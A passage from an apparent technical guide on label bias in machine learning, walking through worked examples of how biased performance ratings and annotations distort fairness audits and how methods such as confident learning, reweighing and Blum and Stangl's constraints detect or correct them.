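Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. About a third of the men and a tenth of the women have positive recorded labels, so a model that predicts a low income for everybody is correct for about 67% of the men and 90% of the women. If more data raises its accuracy for men to 80% and changes nothing for women, the measured gap falls from 23 points to 10. But if a third of the women are truly positive, the model's true accuracy for women was 67% all along, and the true gap has grown from 0 to 13 points.

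A strategy of buying extra labels for whichever group seems to be doing worse could then spend the budget on men. The usual fairness measures count a gap in either direction as equally bad, so they don't show that the strategy has picked the wrong group.

The other experiment used 1,471 tweets, each of which about ten crowdworkers had labelled as offensive or not. For each tweet, the researchers kept only the label from the worker with the largest bias between tweets in African American English and other tweets. They treated labels from an earlier project, which had told its annotators to consider context, as the truth. As one strategy collected more of the biased labels, the measured difference in accuracy between dialects approached zero while the true difference grew. Again, the wrong group appeared disadvantaged in the measured results. In both experiments, uncertainty sampling, which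 picks the cases where the model's prediction is least certain, appeared to be the fairest of the five strategies but was the least fair.

These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. In the income data, the researchers chose the additional skilled women at random, so their education and work histories didn't distinguish them from the other women. Even a model trained on the true labels would have struggled to find them, so the experiment's design made a persistent gap likely. The biased tweet labels were a deliberate worst case, and the supposedly true labels came from a collection in which Sap and colleagues had found signs of bias against African American English. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reference labels may be biased, and think this would have led them to understate the problem.

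Buying more labels went wrong because every new label came from the same faulty source, and because the strategies relied on that source to decide whom to help. An employer can still collect more examples of older technicians, but it has to change how managers rate those technicians before it pays for more ratings. It can also use its knowledge of the workplace to decide which group its managers are likely to have underrated, before looking at any accuracy figures.

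## Auditing labels before training

An employer can check its labels before it trains a model on them. The best checks need information from outside the dataset, such as an account of how people made the labels, another record of the same work, or a second opinion. The employer can also search the dataset itself for suspicious labels. This takes little effort, but it can't establish that a group's labels are wrong.

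### Where the labels came from

The easiest outside information to get is a written history of the label. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, advise firms to document how they define their labels and where their data come from. For a performance rating, the firm would record what quality the rating was meant to capture, who gave it, what instructions they had, and why the company wanted ratings.

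It is easy to overlook why the labels were originally created. Suppose each manager could give two top ratings a year, each with a bonus. A manager might rotate them, giving one this year to someone who missed out last year. That is a reasonable way to share bonuses, but a model trained on the ratings would partly learn whose turn it was. The dataset contains only the ratings, but a few interviews with managers would reveal this practice.

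The history should also record which group the process has probably disfavoured, and why.

### Comparing the label with another outcome

If the company has a second record of the same work, an auditor can use it to compare groups of people who received the same label. Obermeyer and colleagues made a similar comparison when they counted the illnesses of Black and white patients with equal risk scores. A shop could compare the sales per hour of men and women with the same performance rating. If the women sell more at every rating, the ratings may understate their work.

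Random error in the ratings can also create a difference. Suppose supervisors treat everyone alike but are inconsistent. If a group's average rating is m and the reliability of the ratings is r, the best estimate of an employee's true performance is

m + r × (rating − m)

The older estimate of the reliability of one supervisor's ratings is 0.52. With that reliability, if two groups' ratings average 60 and 50, the best estimate of actual performance for an employee rated 70 is 65.2 in the first group and 60.4 in the second. The second estimate is lower because a rating further above the group's average is more likely to include some luck. An auditor who compared employees rated 70 would find those in the second group performing worse, and might conclude that supervisors had been generous to that group.

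This kind of error makes the lower-rated group look worse at any given rating. If that group performs better instead, bias is a more likely explanation than inconsistency, provided the second outcome is fair.

### Rating the same work again

An employer with no second outcome can create one by having more careful raters judge a reference sample. The raters see the same work the original supervisors saw, but not the original label or anything that reveals the worker's group. This suits work that leaves a record, such as reports, code or customer emails, much better than it suits a year of managing a team. Hiding the group is also difficult, as Isley and colleagues found when they removed signs of gender from applications.

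Another option is to test the raters with files that are identical except for a cue to the person's group, such as the name. Half the raters see a man's name and half see a woman's, so that no one sees both versions and guesses the purpose. The test measures how raters respond to one cue today, not the amount of bias in ratings from five years ago. The result also depends on the cue. Törnberg found that language models favoured typically Black names but marked down African American English.

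A reference sample has to be large enough to distinguish bias from chance. Suppose the auditor wants to compare two groups' flip rates, the shares of truly good employees whom supervisors marked "not good". To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of truly good employees needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

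where p₁ and p₂ are the two flip rates. The auditor doesn't know in advance who is truly good, so the number of people to rate again is larger. The last column assumes that half of each group is good.

| Flip rates to tell apart | Truly good employees per group | Employees to rate again per group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 10% | 97 | 194 |
| 20% and 10% | 197 | 394 |
| 15% and 10% | 683 | 1,366 |

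Large employers can manage the first row, but few could manage the last. A firm with 40 men and 40 women, half of them good, could expect to detect only a very large difference, such as 50% against 10%. A non-significant result would be very weak evidence that its labels are fair, so the firm should report the range of flip rates that the sample can't rule out.

Mistakes in the second ratings can also distort an audit. For example, the supervisors' labels might be perfect, but the new raters might wrongly call 10% of the poor employees good. In a group of 100 with 50 good employees, the new raters would add 5 people to the "good" list, and the supervisors would seem to have overlooked 5 of 55 good employees, or 9%. In a group of 100 with only 20 good employees, the new raters would add 8 people, and the supervisors would seem to have overlooked 8 of 28, or 29%. The audit would wrongly show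 serious bias against the second group. Having several people rate a small sample carefully is therefore often better than having one person rate a large sample quickly.

### When several people rate the same cases

If supervisors' ratings overlap, so that several of them have rated some of the same people, a statistical model can separate the strict supervisors from the lenient ones. A common form gives the log-odds that rater r calls person i good as

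qᵢ − sᵣ − bᵣGᵢ

Here qᵢ is the person's quality, sᵣ is the rater's general strictness, and Gᵢ is 1 for members of the group in question and 0 for everyone else. bᵣ is the extra strictness the rater applies to that group. The first two terms make up the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for scoring tests.

*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) describes how Kennedy and colleagues used Rasch methods to measure hate speech. Annotators answered questions about eight aspects of each post, such as whether it humiliated people or incited violence, and the researchers removed annotators who were inconsistent. This measured hate speech more carefully than simply asking whether a post was hate speech, but it cost far more.

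These models can't detect a prejudice that every rater shares. Suppose all the raters are harsher on women by 0.5. The model would fit the ratings exactly as well if every woman's quality were 0.5 lower and no rater were prejudiced.

### Looking for similar people with different labels

Situation testing takes its name from experiments in which investigators send matched pairs of people to apply for the same job or flat. In a dataset, the auditor takes each woman labelled "not good" and finds the ten men and ten women whose existing records are most like hers. If eight of the men but only three of the women are labelled "good", the difference of 50 percentage points suggests that someone should review her case.

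Chance alone produces many smaller differences. If men and women each have a 50% chance of a "good" label, the men will lead by at least 30 points in about 13% of such comparisons. An auditor who checked 300 women at that threshold would expect to flag about 40 even if managers had treated everyone alike.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as similar. If "similar" includes having the same job grade, the test won't detect any prejudice in how grades were assigned. If the definition leaves out something that matters, such as experience, the auditor may mistake a real difference for prejudice.

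Raghavan and Kim suggest a related test called differential prediction. A developer finds the model that best predicts the label in each group and checks whether the two models differ greatly. If they do, people with similar records are receiving different labels depending on their group, which could be due to label bias. Researchers designed most existing measures for simple linear models and are still adapting them to other kinds.

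### Confident learning

The best-known automatic method for finding wrong labels is confident learning, which looks for cases where a model confidently disagrees with the recorded label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) combined earlier techniques into this method in *Confident Learning* and released it as free software called cleanlab. For employees labeled "good" or "not good", the method works as follows.

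1. The developer splits the records into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them and predicts the labels in the fourth. After four rounds, every employee has a predicted probability of being labelled "good" from a model that never saw their record.
2. The developer sets a threshold for each label. The threshold for "good" is the average predicted probability of "good" among employees who have that label, and the threshold for "not good" works in the same way.
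3. An employee counts as confidently "good" if their probability of "good" reaches its threshold. If they reach both thresholds, the more probable label wins. If they reach neither, the method leaves them out of the count.
4. The developer counts how many employees have one label but confidently belong under the other, and scales up the counts to cover the people left out.

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 employees.

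| Recorded label | Confidently "good" | Confidently "not good" | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 190 | 10 | 200 | 400 |
| "Not good" | 60 | 240 | 300 | 600 |

The method could place 300 of the 600 employees in the second row, and 60 of those 300 (20%) look good. Applying that rate to all 600 gives an estimated 120 wrong labels. In the first row, a rate of 5% gives 20 wrong labels among 400 employees, which leaves 380 correct ones. The estimated number of truly good employees is therefore 380 + 120 = 500, and the estimated flip rate, the share of them labeled not good, is 120 of 500, or 24%. The developer can then inspect or remove the most suspicious records.

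The thresholds adjust for a model that is generally too sure of one label. Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if, among other conditions, the model's predictions are close enough to the ideal ones and errors depend only on the true label. The assumption about errors is sensible for many photographs. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the researchers estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile".

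Under label bias, though, errors also depend on the group, and confident learning can fail badly. At the firm with groups A and B, where all 2,000 skill records were the same and managers overlooked 150 good employees in B, the model gives everyone in A a 60% chance of being labeled "good" and everyone in B a 45% chance. The thresholds are about 54% for "good" and 49% for "not good", so everyone in A counts as good and everyone in B as not good. Confident learning therefore flags the 400 people in A labeled "not good" and the 450 people in B labeled "good". All 850 labels are correct, and it flags none of the 150 wrong ones. From these flags, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the managers had been too generous to B.

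Real records are more informative than these, but Li and colleagues found a milder form of the same failure. They created 10,000 artificial records, mislabeling 40% of a smaller group's true positives as negative and 20% of a larger group's true negatives as positive. Ordinary confident learning removed many correct positive labels from the smaller group. This left a higher share of that group's true positives mislabeled than removing records at random would have.

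*Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that additional records make estimates of how many labels are wrong more stable. But when labeling errors depend on a person's group, those estimates can converge on the wrong value, so more data wouldn't solve this problem.

Li and colleagues' remedy, decoupled confident learning, runs the whole procedure separately for each group. A model trained only on B's records can't learn that B has lower labels than A, so it can only learn from differences within B. It did much better than the ordinary method on the artificial data. The way that data was designed contributed to this result. The features predicted the true label in almost unrelated ways in the two groups, so a single model was bound to fit the smaller group badly.

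They also tested the method on posts about young adults and about older people. Kennedy's careful measure of hate speech served as the true label, and the answers to the single question served as the observed label. The decoupled version found more of the wrong labels than the ordinary version, and a similar share of the labels it flagged were wrong. It still assumes that within each group, errors depend only on the true label. If managers mark down mothers but not other women, a model for women can still learn that pattern.

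### An audit of image labels

The most recent test of this approach is in image segmentation, where a label is an outline of an object, such as a tumour, instead of a single word. Annotators may draw outlines too tightly or too loosely for some groups of people. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) adapted confident learning to look for this bias without using correct outlines. It measured how much of each outlined area a model labelled differently with high confidence, and whether the annotator had included too much or too little.

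In one experiment with 30,000 photographs of faces, researchers shrank the outlines on a chosen share of the women's pictures. The disputed area stayed at about 3% for men, but for women it rose from 3.1% with no altered outlines to 9.3% when a quarter were altered and 15.0% when half were. The method also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

An ordinary fairness check would have been misleading. The usual score for segmentation measures how much a predicted outline overlaps with the label. As the share of altered outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap in this score between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when the researchers used the altered labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when they used the original outlines.

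The audit was weaker when the bias was most extreme. When all the women's outlines were too small, the model learned to draw small outlines for women, so its predictions differed less from the labels. The measure of direction shrank from −6.1% when half the outlines were altered to −2.9% when all of them were, and the contrast between men and women also declined. An employer whose managers consistently underrate women has the same problem, because the method depends on finding women whom the managers rated fairly.

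The method's results were also hard to interpret on real skin-lesion images. Before the researchers altered anything, the model's predictions conflicted with 13.9% of the outlined area for patients with lighter skin and 27.2% for patients with darker skin. Annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less accurately, but those lesions may also have been harder for the model to detect. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can reflect the model's mistakes or a harder task as well as wrong labels.

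### The separation measure

Ceccon and colleagues proposed a single number for detecting label bias, which they call the separation difference. It measures how well a model's scores separate people with positive labels from people with negative ones, and whether this is easier for the advantaged group a than for the disadvantaged group d. Two quantities go into it. AUC(a) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive from group a scores higher than a randomly chosen negative from the same group. xAUC(a, d) is the chance that a positive from group a scores higher than a negative from group d. The separation difference is then

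SD = ½ × {[xAUC(a, d) − xAUC(d, a)] + [AUC(a) − AUC(d)]}

Zero means the groups are equally easy to separate, and a positive number means the advantaged group is easier to separate. To test the measure, the researchers changed up to 95% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and calculated the measure from the altered data alone. It rose with the number of changed labels in nearly all the datasets, although the rise was barely noticeable in the COMPAS data on reoffending. The measure stayed fairly steady when the researchers instead removed members of the disadvantaged group or added a feature that revealed group membership.

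That makes it useful for noticing a change when everything else stays the same, but much less useful for judging a single dataset. Ceccon and colleagues don't offer a cutoff between mild and excessive bias, and they note that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

The firm with groups A and B shows why. Everyone in A scores higher than everyone in B, so a positive from A always outranks a negative from B, and a positive from B never outranks a negative from A. Scores within each group are all tied, so both within-group AUCs are 50%. The separation difference is ½ × (1 + 0), or 0.5.

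Another firm could have an identical spreadsheet if its managers made no mistakes but only 450 people in B were good at the job. The separation difference would again be 0.5, and situation testing and confident learning would also give the same results for both firms. No calculation that uses only the spreadsheet can distinguish the two firms, so an auditor needs to know or assume something else, such as that the two groups had the same training and passed the same test of the work.

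### How much bias would change the conclusion

An auditor who can't measure label bias can still ask how much of it would overturn a finding. Fogliato and colleagues developed this approach, called sensitivity analysis, for risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS. They assume a number of hidden positives, people recorded as negative whose true label is positive, then calculate the best and worst cases for where those people might be in the data.

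The same method works for hiring. Suppose a firm tests a model on 100 women, 40 of whom have the label "good". The model accepts 30 of the 40, or 75%, and it also accepts 75% of the men with that label, so the equal-opportunity gap is zero. Now let h be the number of good women whom managers marked "not good". If the men's labels are right, the true share of good women accepted lies between

30 / (40 + h) and (30 + h) / (40 + h)

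With ten hidden women, the share could be as low as 60% if the model rejected them all, or as high as 80% if it accepted them all. If the firm considers a gap of five points too large, three hidden women would be enough to exceed that limit if the model rejected all three, because 30 of 43 is just under 70%. An auditor can then ask whether it is plausible that managers overlooked three good women out of 43.

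If the model rejects a larger share of the good women whom managers overlooked than of those they recognised, the result is worse than it looks. This is likely when the model was trained on those managers' labels.

Some findings turned out to be fragile. For example, COMPAS appeared well calibrated by race as a predictor of rearrest. By one standard test, that conclusion would change if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 had reoffended without being rearrested. If no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could have escaped rearrest, it would take 30 white defendants to change the conclusion.

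Label bias can also make a model appear to have a flaw it doesn't have. Fogliato and colleagues built their own risk model from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The apparent overestimate would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders in the data had committed new crimes without being caught. That would mean only 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

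The method assumes very little about which people the labels miss, so its ranges can be too wide to help. COMPAS ranks a white defendant who was rearrested above one who wasn't about 69% of the time. If another 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, the true figure could be anywhere from 51%, barely better than chance, to 84%. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) adds that researchers have tried the approach on only a few standard datasets, which don't represent the many kinds and levels of label error.

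### When group membership is a guess

All these audits except the written history require knowing which group each person belongs to, and many organisations don't record that information. In the United States, auditors often guess race from a person's name and address. They combine census figures on how common the surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, and some also use the first name.

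*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested such guesses of people's race on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Of the voters the method guessed were Black, 74% had said they were. But the method identified only 65% of the voters who said they were Black, and guessed that most of the remaining 35% were white.

Wrong guesses about race mix the groups together, so they usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose managers have a flip rate of 25% for Black employees and 10% for white ones. If a quarter of the people guessed to be Black are white, the flip rate in that group will appear to be about 21%. If a tenth of the people guessed to be white are Black, the rate in that group will appear to be 11.5%. The true gap of 15 points would then look like less than 10, and the auditor would need about 222 truly good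 employees in each group to detect it, instead of 97.

Guessing people's race can also make a gap look larger. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to typical car insurance prices for their age, sex and postcode. By self-reported race, Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Placing some voters in the wrong group would by itself have reduced the apparent gap to $1.71, but the guesses produced a gap of $3.42. The method makes more mistakes in postcodes where one race predominates, and those mistakes were related to insurance prices there. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the guesses made the gap look smaller.

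An auditor therefore can't assume that the true gap is at least as large as the one found with guessed groups. The same could happen with performance ratings if a company's harshest managers worked in neighbourhoods where the guesses were least accurate. Xin and colleagues suggest asking a trusted third party to hold people's own answers and run the comparison, so the company never sees those answers.

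### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act legally requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruiting, promoting and evaluating workers, to do some of this work. They must manage their training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This covers how they label and clean the data, where the data came from, and why any personal data were originally collected. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure, which amounts to naming the construct.

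Developers have to examine the data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. As adopted, the article also lets developers process sensitive information such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards, which could spare some of them from having to guess that information.

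The Act doesn't prescribe a test for biased labels. Ceccon and colleagues describe the wording of such rules as vague and say it leaves developers unsure how much checking is enough. A developer who found a low separation difference would have examined the data in some sense, but learned little about whether the managers were fair.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The date that applies to a developer in December 2026 depends on whether that amendment has become law and in what form.

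### Why the four-fifths comparison doesn't test the label

Many American developers rely on a simpler check, the four-fifths comparison of selection rates, which uses only the model's decisions and each person's group. Raghavan and Kim point out that, with enough applicants, a model that accepted people at random would pass any such test even though it predicted nothing. A model can also pass at one cutoff while ranking a group lower overall, so an employer who interviews people in rank order will still see that group last.

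An auditor could apply the same comparison to the labels by dividing one group's share of "good" labels by the other's. But if equal shares of men and women are truly good, and managers err only by overlooking a fraction f of the good women, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1 − f. Managers could overlook a fifth of the good women and still pass with a ratio of 0.8. If half the men and 35% of the women are truly good, accurate labels give a ratio of 0.7 and fail.

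The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that accepts 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that accepts 90% and 73%. The first fails the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.75 and the second passes with 0.81, although the second rejects far more Black applicants who would have been accepted at the white rate. They add that the four-fifths threshold was never a legal rule, and that courts usually also ask whether a difference could be due to chance.

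Biased labels can't hide a difference in selection rates between groups, so Raghavan and Kim want to keep comparisons of these rates as a safeguard, alongside tests of how accurately a model predicts the label for each group. When a model selects far fewer women than men, the employer has a reason to check the managers' ratings for the cause.

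## Correcting biased labels before training

The most reliable way to fix biased labels is to have careful raters judge everyone's work again, but few employers can afford that. Cheaper methods keep the managers' labels and correct for the bias with arithmetic. A developer can change some of the labels, weight some records more than others, or adjust the algorithm to account for how often the labels are wrong.

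The firm with groups A and B is useful for comparing these methods because the right answer is known. All 2,000 records are identical, and 600 of the 1,000 people in each group are good at the job. But managers overlooked 150 of the good employees in B, so a model that can tell the groups apart scores people in A at 60% and people in B at 45%. A successful correction would raise B's score to 60% without changing A's.

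### Making the groups' labels match

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method called massaging. It changes some of the disadvantaged group's negative labels to positive, and the same number of the other group's positive labels to negative, until both groups have the same share of positives. The number of labels to change in each group is

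M = gap in positive rates × (size of A × size of B) / total size

The developer chooses whose labels to change by training a preliminary model on the biased data and looking for borderline cases. In Kamiran and Calders's example, four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants get jobs. The gap is 40 points, so one pair of labels must change (M = 1). The method gives a positive label to the rejected woman with the highest score (40%) and a negative label to the accepted man with the lowest (69%), which leaves each sex with three positive labels.

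At the firm, M is 0.15 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000, or 75. Massaging changes 75 labels in B from negative to positive and 75 in A from positive to negative, which leaves each group with 525 positive labels, or 52.5%.

This makes the labels less accurate. The records are identical, so the preliminary model can't pick out the people whom managers overlooked. Of the 75 people promoted in B, about 20 would be good employees and 55 would not. All 75 demoted in A would be good employees. The number of wrong labels therefore rises from 150 to about 259. With more informative records, the method would find more of the overlooked employees, because they should resemble the ones managers recognised.

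The firm's decisions still improve because the model learns each group's rate. Everyone now scores 52.5%, as they did when the model couldn't tell the groups apart, so the firm accepts everyone at a 50% cutoff but no one at 55%.

The corrected rate falls short of the true 60% because Kamiran and Calders keep the total number of positive labels fixed. They had in mind banks and universities with a limited number of loans or places. In this example, the shortfall does no harm when an employer fills a fixed number of jobs from the top of a ranking, because it lowers everyone's score equally.

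Their other main method, reweighing, leaves the labels alone and changes how much each record counts in training. The weight compares how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated with how common it is in the data:

weight = (share of staff in the group × share of staff with the label) / share of staff with both

| | Number of people | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
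| A, labelled "good" | 600 | 0.875 | 525 |
| A, labelled "not good" | 400 | 1.19 | 475 |
| B, labelled "good" | 450 | 1.17 | 525 |
| B, labelled "not good" | 550 | 0.86 | 475 |

The result is again 52.5% in both groups. Reweighing guarantees equal rates in the training data, as *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) confirmed on three standard datasets, but a model trained on that data may still treat the groups unequally. In one set of experiments in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), reweighing usually made models a little fairer, but some of the gap remained and performance fell in every scenario.

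Kamiran and Calders also proved that when two groups are the same size, a model that reproduces the labels perfectly must lose at least half a point of accuracy for every point of the gap it removes. At the firm that comes to 7.5 points, but accuracy here means agreement with the managers' labels. They acknowledged that matching the labels is a debatable goal if a biased process produced them, but kept it because any alternative would require an assumption about which people had the wrong label.

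### Working back to the true labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, make such an assumption. They suppose that the true labels satisfy some fairness rule, such as equal rates of positives in every group, and that whoever assigned the recorded labels was trying to be accurate. The recorded labels are therefore as close to the true ones as they can be, given the amount of bias in them. Jiang and Nachum measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The true labels then follow from the recorded ones by a formula:

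true probability of label y ∝ recorded probability of label y × exp[Σ λₖcₖ(x, y)]

Here x is a person's features, cₖ expresses the k-th fairness rule as a number, and λₖ is the strength of the correction for that rule. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

For a rule that requires equal rates, the formula means that bias multiplied the odds of a "good" label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Group B's recorded odds are 45 to 55, or 0.82, and its true odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying the recorded odds by 1.83 therefore undoes the bias.

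The developer doesn't know that factor in advance, so the method searches for it:

1. Train a model with equal weights on all records.
2. Compare each listed group's average score with the average for everyone.
3. If a group scores too low, increase its λ. This gives its positive labels more weight and its negative labels less.
4. Train the model again with the new weights, and repeat until the differences are close to zero.

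The outcome depends on which groups the developer lists. If the developer lists only B, the loop raises B's score until it reaches 60%, which is correct. If the developer lists both groups, as in Jiang and Nachum's tests on benchmark data, the loop raises B's score and lowers A's until they meet at about 52.6%. The closeness assumption also favours this lower figure, because the smallest distortion that could create a 15-point gap would raise one group's labels slightly and lower the other's slightly. The developer can't tell from the labels alone whether managers underrated B, overrated A or did both.

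The assumption of a constant factor may also be wrong. Suppose managers overlook a quarter of B's good employees, whatever their records. Someone in B whose record gives a 90% chance of being good then has a 67.5% chance of a "good" label. Multiplying the odds by 1.83 raises that only to 79%. Someone with a 20% chance of being good has a 15% chance of the label, which the same factor raises to 24%. The correction would still underrate the strongest people in B, and it would overrate the weakest.

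Jiang and Nachum tested their method on five standard datasets under four definitions of fairness. In 15 of the 20 comparisons, it came closer to the chosen definition than an uncorrected model, a method that adjusts a finished model's outputs, and one that penalises unfairness during training. Accuracy sometimes fell sharply. On data about crime in American communities, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1% when the researchers required equal rates. But they scored these tests against the recorded labels, so the results can't show whether the method recovered the true ones.

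In a further experiment, where the true labels were known, the researchers changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images in a large collection of handwritten digits to "2". A model trained on the altered labels was 88.2% accurate on correctly labelled test images, compared with 96.2% for their method and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. This is good evidence that the weights can undo a known distortion. But the researchers had set the method to predict "2" for 10% of images, which was the true share. An employer would likewise need to know what share of each group is truly good.

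### When a fairness constraint finds the right decisions

A developer can also leave the data unchanged and restrict which models the algorithm may choose. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked when this leads to the model that would be best on the true labels.

In the labelling-bias model, the best possible rule accepts the same share of groups A and B. The features don't fully determine who is good, so even this rule makes mistakes, at the same rate η in both groups. Managers label everyone in A correctly, but they give each truly good member of B a negative label with probability f, the flip rate. The algorithm then looks for the model that is most accurate on these labels and has no equal-opportunity gap, which means it accepts the same share of each group's recorded positives.

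The best rule meets this constraint even on the biased labels. Managers overlook B's good employees at random, so the ones they recognise are typical of the rest, and the rule accepts the same share of them. Rejecting all of B is no longer an option unless the model also rejects all of A, which would create many errors there. If r is B's share of the data, the algorithm finds the best rule, given enough data, when

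(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2f) − η] > 0

At the firm, r is 0.5. The best rule accepts everyone and is wrong about 40% of them, so η is 0.4. With these values, the condition holds for any flip rate below one-third. Counting labels gives the same threshold. The constraint forces the firm to accept everyone or reject everyone, and accepting everyone matches more labels as long as more than half of the 2,000 are positive. Without the constraint, the firm rejects everyone in B once the flip rate passes one-sixth.

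A larger group A makes the method more robust. If group B makes up no more than a third of the data and η is below 25%, the constraint works at any flip rate below 100%.

Similar constraints can fail. Equalized odds also requires a model to accept the same share of each group's recorded negatives. When the best rule accepts B's overlooked good employees, each one counts as a wrongly accepted negative, so the rule looks unfair and the algorithm excludes it. Blum and Stangl also give an example where demographic parity fails because some of B's good members are missing from the data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) later proved a recovery result for demographic parity under its own conditions.

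Blum and Stangl also propose a simpler form of reweighing, in which only B's positive labels get extra weight. At the firm, that weight is 1.83, which gives B the equivalent of 825 positive labels and 550 negative ones, matching the true rate of 60%. This works even if the model can't tell the groups apart, because the combined data would have 1,425 weighted positives out of a weighted total of 2,375, so everyone would score 60%.

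Comparing rates in this way can miss the bias completely when hiring was also biased. Suppose a quarter of each group is truly good, and unprejudiced hiring would have given the firm 400 employees from B, 100 of them good. The firm demanded more from B, so it hired all 100 good people but only 100 of the 300 weaker ones. Managers then failed to label half of the good employees as good. The records show 50 "good" employees and 150 others, so the labeled rate is a quarter, the same as the true rate. Reweighing would change nothing, although half of B's good employees have the wrong label. The equal-opportunity constraint still finds the best rule.

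All these proofs assume unlimited data and random errors. If managers mostly overlook mothers, the women they recognise aren't typical of all good female employees, and the best rule may no longer satisfy the constraint.

### Using known error rates

A developer who knows how often the labels are wrong doesn't need to assume that the groups are equal. Let q be the share of a group with a positive label, f its flip rate, and g the share of its truly negative cases that managers labelled positive. The true share of positives is then

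(q − g) / (1 − f − g)

For B this is 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%. The calculation uses nothing from group A, so it would work equally well if the groups really differed.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into training. The developer writes the suspected bias as short rules with probabilities, for example that a good employee in B has a 25% chance of being labeled "not good". A neural network estimates the true label, the rules convert this estimate into a prediction of the recorded label, and training compares that prediction with the managers' labels. If the network estimates that 60% of employees in B are good, the rules predict that 60% × 0.75 = 45% will be labeled good, which matches the data. After training, the firm drops the rules and scores applicants with the network's estimate of the true label.

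The network can't reliably learn the flip rate at the same time. A true rate of 45% with no flips, 60% with a flip rate of 25%, and 90% with a flip rate of 50% all fit B's labels equally well. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore take the flip rates from background knowledge or from a small set of cases with both biased and unbiased labels.

A small reference sample gives only a rough correction. If it contains 100 truly good employees from B and managers had overlooked 25 of them, the flip rate could be from about 17% to 33%. B's true rate would then be between 54% and 68%. The firm should therefore accept B if its cutoff is 50%, but at a cutoff of 60% the sample is too small to show whether it should.

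Another approach combines recorded outcomes with experts' decisions. Maria De-Arteaga, Artur Dubrawski and Alexandra Chouldechova proposed it in 2018 for selective labels, where nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done. If experts almost always make the same decision about a type of case, the developer uses that decision as the missing label. For instance, if every recruiter rejects applicants for a driving job who have no licence, a developer can reasonably label them unsuitable. But recruiters may also agree because they share a prejudice, so the developer needs a reason to think that their agreement is based on knowledge.

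### Trusting the data or presuming equality

Each of these methods depends on something the biased labels can't supply, such as a reference sample, a known error rate, confidence in certain experts, or a belief about how common good employees are in each group. Blum and Stangl relate their own assumptions to two worldviews that Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian distinguished in 2016. Under "what you see is what you get," the data are a fairly accurate record of the qualities that matter, so a gap in the labels reflects a gap in ability. Under "we're all equal," the groups have the same abilities, so a gap in the labels comes from faulty measurement.

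Both views fit the firm's data equally well. The table shows how often the firm would make the right decision under each.

| What the firm does | If 600 people in B are good | If 450 people in B are good |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the labels, so accepts A and rejects B | 50% | 57.5% |
| Presumes equality, so accepts everyone | 60% | 52.5% |

The firm relies on an assumption about bias whether it corrects the labels or leaves them alone. Trusting biased labels lowers its accuracy by 10 points, while correcting accurate ones lowers it by 5. If these are the only possibilities and every wrong decision matters equally, the firm should correct the labels when it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that they are biased. The threshold would be different at another firm, but the same comparison applies.

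Outside evidence can make the assumption of equality between groups more credible. Blum and Stangl point to certain crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups, although research suggests that the groups commit these crimes at similar rates. Some methods assume equality without requiring such evidence. *GFLC* (2025), for example, presents a method that corrects suspicious labels while pushing the groups towards demographic parity.

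The truth may also lie between the two views. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders criticise earlier methods for removing the whole gap between groups even when something like education explains part of it. Suppose 80% of people with a certain qualification are good at a job, and 40% of people without it are. If half of group A and a quarter of group B have the qualification, 60% of A and 50% of B will be good. If managers label 60% of A and 45% of B "good", only 5 points of the 15-point gap need correcting, because the qualification explains the other 10. The employer may also have to consider separately whether B had a fair chance to earn the qualification.

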